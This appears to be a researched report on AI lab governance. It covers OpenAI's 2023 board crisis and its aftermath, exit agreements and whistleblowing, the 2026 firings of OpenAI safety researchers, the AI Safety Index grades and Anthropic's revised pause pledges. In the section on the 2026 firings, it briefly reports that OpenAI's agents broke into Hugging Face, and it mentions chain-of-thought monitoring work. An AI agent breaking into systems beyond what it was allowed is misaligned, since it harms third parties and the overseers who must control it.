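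The directors gave in on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Taylor told the staff about the changes on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman said that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

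Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, when three more directors joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who came in after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left, The Mendocino Voice reported.

### What Altman told the board

The directors' reasons came out over the next two and a half years, first in interviews and then in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, had brought that lawsuit in 2024 over the organization's nonprofit mission.

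Toner gave the first long account in May 2024. She told a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her best-known example was that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." This example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect it to become so popular.

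Toner gave a more serious example in the same interview, excerpted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*. She said Altman presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI and never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. If that is accurate, Altman failed to declare a conflict of interest to the people responsible for managing it. Toner also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions.

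Others gave similar accounts under oath. McCauley described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The memo was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

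Musk's lawyer asked Altman about these four people while Altman was on the witness stand. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported.

Four senior witnesses are a lot, but they were not all independent of one another. Sutskever testified in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not checked her stories with the other people involved, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. In one section of the memo, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. He admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

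In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. But Sutskever, who was no ally of Altman's by then, thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish, and at one point he supported her removal. A chief executive may reasonably object when a director praises a competitor in print, but it would not be reasonable to lie to the other directors about it. Toner's account is the main evidence that Altman did.

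Murati and the two outside directors described their own dealings with Altman, so their testimony doesn't depend on the memo. It is likely that the board often lacked information it needed, and OpenAI's management did not meet the demand for disclosure even towards its own directors. It is less certain that Altman deliberately lied.

### What the board told everyone else

The board also failed to meet the demand for disclosure. After accusing Altman of a lack of candour, the directors gave employees, Microsoft and the public only the same short statement, and even Shear had to threaten to quit to get more.

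The board may have stayed silent partly to protect its sources. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought that if Altman heard of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Much of the evidence could be traced to Murati, who was running the company by Friday afternoon, and the directors could hardly have explained their decision in detail without exposing her. In her deposition, Toner complained that Murati had no interest in telling her team what part she had played. Toner said Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

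Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, yet he felt he could report on Altman only through disappearing messages. This suggests that staff lacked safe channels for raising concerns, but it doesn't excuse the directors' poor preparation. Before the dismissal, they could have hired a law firm to interview the people named in the memo, and asked Murati what she was willing to say in public. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's departure, a serious misjudgment given that he had worked with them for years.

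### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry, notice to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

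That last phrase helped Altman, but it sets a low standard, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring dismissal. The review is consistent with either a reasonable dismissal or a mistaken one. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This finding concerns only the directors' motives, not the quality of OpenAI's safety work. It is also compatible with Toner's account, because a director might stop trusting a chief executive for giving wrong answers about safety procedures without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

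Critics objected that OpenAI released only a summary. OODA Loop reported that the lawyers had submitted a report, while OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings to the committee but no written report. Either way, outsiders can't tell which of the alleged incidents WilmerHale confirmed. Companies have decent reasons to keep such findings private, including promises to witnesses and the risk of lawsuits, and Musk had already filed one. But OpenAI could still have published a short finding on each main allegation with the names removed.

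Taylor and Summers were also in an awkward position to oversee the review. They had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman, and the committee then recommended that the board endorse his return. Sutskever testified under oath that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The review partly meets the demand for an outside audit, since a named firm did the work and the public got a summary. But OpenAI announced no standard for WilmerHale to judge anyone by, and OpenAI, as the client, issued the summary.

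The board also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Sutskever might not have resorted to disappearing emails if he had had such a hotline and trusted the people who answered it.

### How *Musk v. OpenAI* ended

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's leadership and sought money for its charitable arm. OpenAI dismissed the suit as sour grapes and an attempt to slow a rival to xAI, which Musk owned.

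David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits, charging $1,500 an hour. He said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a required safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts, which were uncertain, as Sutskever's testimony on GPT-4 Turbo shows. Schizer also testified about whether the nonprofit had given away too much to investors, and OpenAI's lawyer responded by pointing out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion.

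The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI left no ruling on whether Altman misled his board. After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict on 18 May and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that the jurors also did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

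The litigation produced sworn testimony under hostile questioning, which is better evidence than podcasts and posts. Sutskever is perhaps the most useful witness. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him reasons to go easy on it. Yet he confirmed the accusations in his memo and admitted he had done little to check them, so his testimony hurt both sides.

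### Why the dismissal failed

Toner and McCauley believe they were right about Altman and that no board could have held out. In 2024 they wrote that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and argued for outside regulation. Others thought the directors had simply done the job badly. MacLellan (2023) wrote during the crisis that they appeared to be "massively bungling a CEO's firing".

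Altman has taken a position somewhere in between. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial*. On the stand, he added that the old board had rehired him and appointed its successors. That is formally correct, since nobody took away the directors' powers. They could have refused to resign and kept control of a company with few employees left.

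The testimony gives some support both to the directors' judgment of Altman and to the criticism that they handled his dismissal badly. It is harder to tell whether a competent board would have won. If the directors lost because they gave no reasons, a board that had documented its case, found a willing successor and warned Microsoft might well have kept the staff. But employees also held equity, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. If that was why the directors lost, better preparation would have prolonged the fight without changing the result.

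Shear's demand for evidence supports the view that the board's silence was the problem, but the conduct of Murati and Sutskever counts against it. They knew the case against Altman better than anyone, since Murati had supplied much of it and Sutskever had written it up, yet within three days both were working for his return. Sharing the evidence more widely might therefore have changed fewer minds than the board's critics assume. But neither of them had explained it to the staff, so nobody knows how 770 employees would have reacted to a fair summary on Friday afternoon.

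Staff messages from that weekend might show whether employees signed the letter out of loyalty, for the money or because their colleagues had. If employees with little or no equity signed as readily as those with a lot, the planned share sale probably mattered less than many people think. WilmerHale's full findings would show how strong a case the directors could have made.

The crisis disproves the idea that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is enough. It is only one case, so it cannot show how often boards with these powers lose, and the effects of poor preparation and financial pressure cannot be separated because both were present. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors now have similar rights over companies far larger than OpenAI was then, with staff who own shares and partners who have billions at stake. Neither group has yet tried to remove a chief executive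 against the wishes of the staff.

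## Confidentiality terms, firings and resignations

A board that depends on management for information needs employees who can tell it what is going wrong. In 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist thought a disappearing email was the safest way to tell its board. Staff at several AI safety organizations have since said that speaking up had negative consequences for them or was forbidden, and most of the public cases come from OpenAI.

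### Equity in return for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI's documents let it cancel departing employees' vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave a company. At OpenAI, this equity consisted of units in the company's profits that vested over several years, and it made up much of employees' pay.

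An engineer with $1 million in vested units who resigned over safety, for example, would keep the money by signing but could never criticize OpenAI in public or explain why. Refusing would put the whole sum at risk. OpenAI could also apply pressure by barring people from selling their units. The units did not trade on any market, so staff could turn them into cash only in sales that the company organized, and the documents let OpenAI decide who took part.

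Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April without signing, was one of the few people free to discuss them. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth. Secret terms like these can last a long time because the people who know about them have either promised silence or must give up a lot of money to talk.

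Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. The signature means he approved the terms, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sometimes sign things they haven't read closely. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, it could work as long as departing employees believed it.

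On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement agreement unless it bound both sides, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. OpenAI reversed itself within a week of the first article, but nothing suggests it would have done so if no article had appeared.

### Aschenbrenner and the *Right to Warn* letter

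OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team studying how to control very capable AI, in April 2024. Press reports at the time attributed the firing to a leak. Aschenbrenner gave his own account on a podcast in June. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, introduced that account as what had happened "at least according to Leopold".

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. When he shared it with board members, the personnel department gave him a formal warning. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI objected to a passage about when it expected to build AI that could match people at most work. The company denied that his security concerns had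 led to his dismissal and disputed many of his other claims.

We have only his word for what happened with the warning, but if his account is right, the warning is more troubling than the dismissal. A company may discipline someone for sending documents to outsiders, but employees are supposed to be able to bypass management by going to the directors.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the *Right to Warn* letter that June. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) described it as a call for transparency and better whistleblower protection, and VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the full text. The signatories wanted labs to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risks, and never withhold vested pay as punishment for such criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with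 the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization, and for staff to be free to discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They asked labs not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

A lab could reject that last request in good faith, because it lets the employee decide when the other routes have failed. An honest reason for rejecting the first request is much harder to find. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, presumably because they feared for their jobs.

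In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for useful tips. OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The complainants also said that staff had to waive their right to a reward. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar reports to regulators. That may be true of its intentions, but employees deciding whether to contact the SEC can rely only on what the contract says.

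Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, also used non-disparagement terms. In mid-2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged that some former Anthropic employees had signed agreements they could not mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum in July that the company had by default put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He conceded that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

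Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, because people who refused to sign lost only severance, the extra money offered to them on leaving, and kept everything they had already earned. But McCandlish also wrote that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later signed *Right to Warn*, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal its existence or its terms. Anthropic had since released him from it.

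Anthropic began cleaning up its terms nine days after OpenAI's reversal, which suggests that the scandal at OpenAI prompted it. In October 2024 Anthropic added to its safety framework a promise not to use such terms to stop people raising safety concerns, or to hide that the terms existed.

### Who has published a whistleblowing policy

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other leading lab. Transformer was not very impressed. The policy offers few specific guarantees, and reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the complaint turned into a lawsuit. Most staff work "at will", so OpenAI can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they may have valuable future payouts to lose.

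By July 2025 OpenAI was still the only one of six leading AI developers with a public whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, Koch's group, then launched a campaign in Washington with a coalition of whistleblowing organizations, scholars and AI safety groups. They asked each lab to first publish its policy, and then release regular figures on how people used it and what happened afterwards.

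The figures would be more informative than the policy, which would probably look much the same at a company that ignored every report. A lab might disclose, for example, that it received 40 reports in a year, investigated 30 and upheld 8, and that five of the people who reported had left within six months. An outsider could compare those numbers with another lab's or with the previous year's.

Anthropic was the second lab to publish its policy, at the end of 2025. Koch welcomed the decision, telling Transformer that the company had acted without direct pressure from regulators or a public scandal. This was a little generous, given the severance agreements and SB 53, which was about to require large developers to give risk staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, though not to publish a policy. OpenAI had not committed to releasing figures on reports and outcomes.

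Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Meta, which talks about AI safety much less than OpenAI or Anthropic does, used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, once its director of public policy, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company.

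Employees may not trust a policy even if they can read it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former lab staff and found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that a formal report would quietly damage a career without leading to a dismissal.

These interviews are good evidence that such fears exist but poor evidence of how common they are. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. Every insider the group had spoken to favoured publishing the policies, which would be unlikely in a random sample of employees. The word "many" is also imprecise. A better survey would draw names at random from each lab's staff list and report how many people declined to answer, but only the labs have those lists.

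Internal reporting channels matter because most whistleblowers try them first. About three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award winners had raised the problem inside their company before going to the regulator.

### OpenAI's three firings in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. Korbak and Balesni had also helped to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

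OpenAI has given only a brief public explanation. On 9 October, it announced that a "thorough investigation found" the fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Some of the sensitive information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026).

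The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups on 8 October, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that they had followed the company's working norms at the time.

Each of them faced a different accusation, or none that they could identify. In a post that Forlini quoted, Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had told him only orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he was working on it.

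Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Messages from her account and the executive's arrived in the same inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to cut off her access.

Balesni had been working with other labs on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that board members and top executives knew about this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

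All three denied leaking to The Information, which had run an article in September about a new OpenAI model that might be harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had harmed their work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, as summarized in Mercer (2026), *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI had not approved Signal for work, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

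METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists Greenblatt among the three investigators who worked inside OpenAI for six days. Messaging him about that investigation might have been part of Korbak's job, but messages about unrelated model designs would be much harder to defend. The public doesn't know when the chats took place or what they were about.

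Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three people, that Korbak was in regular contact with METR, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. They disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether anything that left the company was confidential. The Next Web's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026) reported that the researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Balesni did share documents after editing them, so the two sides may simply disagree about whether he had removed enough.

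OpenAI had good reasons to be strict. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Safety advocates also want labs to guard their secrets well, and Aschenbrenner complained about poor security in 2024. A lab can't easily protect its secrets if each researcher decides alone what is safe to share. The disappearing messages may have erased evidence that would clear the researchers or justify the company.

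OpenAI says its policies were clear, and it could publish the relevant ones without revealing anything about its models. It could also let an outsider compare the surviving messages with those policies and with what other employees routinely sent to METR. The firings would look selective if colleagues did the same things without punishment, but most of the criticism would no longer be persuasive if the three fired employees had ignored a written instruction.

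The three may not have been whistleblowers. The word doesn't appear in their letter, which mostly describes people doing assigned work with outside experts. Even if they had been raising an alarm, the law would probably not have protected them. In a post that Nolan quoted, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that California's protections don't cover reports to private groups. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect reports to outside safety groups. *Right to Warn*, by contrast, had asked labs to let staff take concerns to an independent organization.

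The effect on other employees doesn't depend on that legal question. Wang wrote that OpenAI's message to its staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". OpenAI had previously tolerated a good deal of open debate. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But if the three are right that behaviour OpenAI treated as normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next, cautious employees will now say less. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which seems a modest request.

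They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to restrict METR's access. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other groups would work with it under agreed terms.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to The Next Web, their letter also said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that they had to test quickly to meet the planned release dates. Nobody claims that OpenAI punished the two employees, but their warning made no apparent difference, even though they used the internal route as intended.

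### Leaving in protest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

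Neither resignation shows that a lab retaliated against anyone. The resignations are better evidence that exit terms have improved, since Robinson could criticize OpenAI soon after leaving. Under the agreements in force before May 2024, the same criticism might have cost a departing employee years of earned pay. Robinson had seen how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, which makes the criticism more credible than an outsider's, but readers need to know which incidents led Robinson to use the word "broken".

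On 8 October, the day the three researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). A lab loses expertise and some respectability when such staff leave. But SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess and manage catastrophic risk. If they all followed Bengio's advice, the labs would lose the employees with the strongest legal right to report dangers they see there.

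OpenAI and Anthropic are both rated "partly met" on protecting staff who speak up. OpenAI's policy is public, it has an anonymous hotline, and former employees may criticize it, but its exit agreements were a serious lapse and the dispute over the firings remains open. Anthropic's lapse was smaller and it corrected the terms, though only after OpenAI's terms had become a scandal. A lab that keeps its policy private is rated "cannot be checked".

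### Nonlinear and the small nonprofits

Safety nonprofits rarely have millions of dollars in equity that they could threaten to withhold from a departing employee. But in a small organization, the person causing a problem may also be the only person an employee can complain to.

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that supported new AI safety projects, became the best-known example. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked for the organization behind LessWrong, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* after interviewing two former employees, identified by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled with the founders, Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, and received little cash pay. They said that the line between work and household errands was blurred, that they depended on the founders for money and housing, and that they feared the founders would damage their careers if they complained.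 Pace paid each of them $5,000 for speaking out. Spartz had threatened to sue if Pace published before Nonlinear could present its evidence.

Nonlinear published a long reply in December 2023, with screenshots and messages, and denied most of the accusations. The founders said the employees had agreed to a package that covered housing, food and travel and was worth several times their cash pay. They accused Alice of making false claims and complained that Pace had refused to wait a week for their documents. Pace's defenders answered that the sources feared retaliation and that a delay would have given the founders time to apply pressure. Some readers who had believed the first post changed their minds about parts of it, while others thought the reply confirmed that the arrangement had been unhealthy.

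A reader can't settle every claim from two sets of selected messages, but the employees fairly clearly had no trusted person independent of the founders to turn to. An outside board member or a paid mediator could have heard them in private, asked the founders for their records and reached a finding before anyone posted anything. That would also have protected Woods and Spartz, who first had to answer the accusations in public. The dispute is weak evidence about larger nonprofits with personnel staff and formal contracts.

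A charity can answer "yes" to Form 990's question about a whistleblower policy without attaching the policy. The policy could be a careful procedure with an outside contact or one paragraph a lawyer copied from a template. Some of the AI safety groups that joined the 2025 campaign told labs that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets and that publishing them costs almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to a charity with twenty employees. Any nonprofit that has not put its policy online should be rated "cannot be checked", and one that signed the campaign has also failed to do what it asked of others.

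### Disputes that stay private

Counting these cases would be a poor way to rank organizations, because only disputes that became public can be counted. OpenAI has far more public cases than Google DeepMind or any nonprofit. That may be because it treats critics worse, but it also has a large staff, constant press attention and a tradition of open argument. Former employees of a small charity may keep quiet because they will need a reference from its director or a grant from the same few funders for their next job.

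Strict secrecy can make an organization look better. In April 2024, an outsider who compared OpenAI and Anthropic by their public disputes over exit agreements would have found almost nothing at either. Both were using non-disparagement terms, and some of the people who had signed them could not say so. Publishing figures on internal reports would reduce this problem if someone independent checked them. The figures would still leave out employees like the one who felt uncomfortable even asking how the reporting system worked.

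## Scorecards that grade AI companies

Public disputes reveal little about labs whose critics stay silent. Scorecards are meant to correct for this by grading every lab on the same questions. The best-known example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reached its fourth edition in July.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Institute's staff collected evidence on nine labs up to 3 June 2026. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese lab Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

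Seven outside experts gave each lab a letter grade in the domains they knew well. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, so one reviewer might focus on a lab's legal structure and another on how it treats dissenters. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

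| Lab | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

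Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the lab has published its policy, how the policy compares with 29 items of good practice, and how the lab has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the lab's legal structure. The grade therefore mainly measures protection for staff, with some weight on the board. Outside review is graded under risk assessment, where reviewers found that almost no lab had a genuinely independent check on its safety tests. None of the 37 indicators covers conflicts of interest among a lab's own directors and executives.

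On the Institute's ten-point scale for the quality of whistleblowing policies, Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, so the gap between Anthropic's B and Google DeepMind's C- must come mostly from structure, openness and past conduct. Reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated critics worse than their policies promised. In OpenAI's case, they cited the January firing of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Meta lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

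Some of this evidence is weak. The sheet on Google DeepMind describes three recent complaints, but two came from other parts of Google, and a London judge had dismissed one of those. For Anthropic's structure, the staff reused their text from summer 2025, which describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers but not the board seat that fell vacant in May 2026, so Anthropic's B may be slightly generous. OpenAI received its C before it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn.

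The Institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both under current harms. The questions in the other five domains stayed the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework in April, with more detail on how its models might cause harm. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It answered the winter survey but not this one, and SpaceX bought it in February. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may mean very little, since its score is only 0.02 below the value of a C+. The panel also gained a member, so a small grade change could reflect the new reviewer's standards.

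### Pledges to pause

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause at a danger threshold even if their competitors carried on.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. The company published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched sets of safeguards to levels of capability and required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

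The promise later had an exception. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

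The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to follow them only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

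One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to attempt ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic could therefore carry out its whole plan and continue development without making the argument it recommends to every developer.

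Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful lab paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before it ended. The company also complained that the US government had moved slowly, and that no single company could provide the strictest security it might need. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would go against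 the policy's purpose.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic gave them openly. But Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one lab pauses while reckless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Every lab can make the same argument, and if they all rely on it, none will pause first.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. A company may revise a voluntary policy, and Anthropic changed this one before reaching the levels where a pause would have been hardest on the company. But some outsiders had understood the pledge as firmer than that. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not give in to the Sirens. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety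 restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member used the same image to explain what the new policy avoids. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. That last view goes too far, since Anthropic did put stricter safeguards in place in May 2025 to comply with its policy. Still, it is reasonable to put less trust in a pledge that a lab can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep.

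The new policy is better on disclosure and outside review, which could expose a dangerous decision but would not prevent one. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and grade its own progress towards public goals. For sufficiently capable models, it must also appoint outside reviewers who are free of major conflicts of interest.

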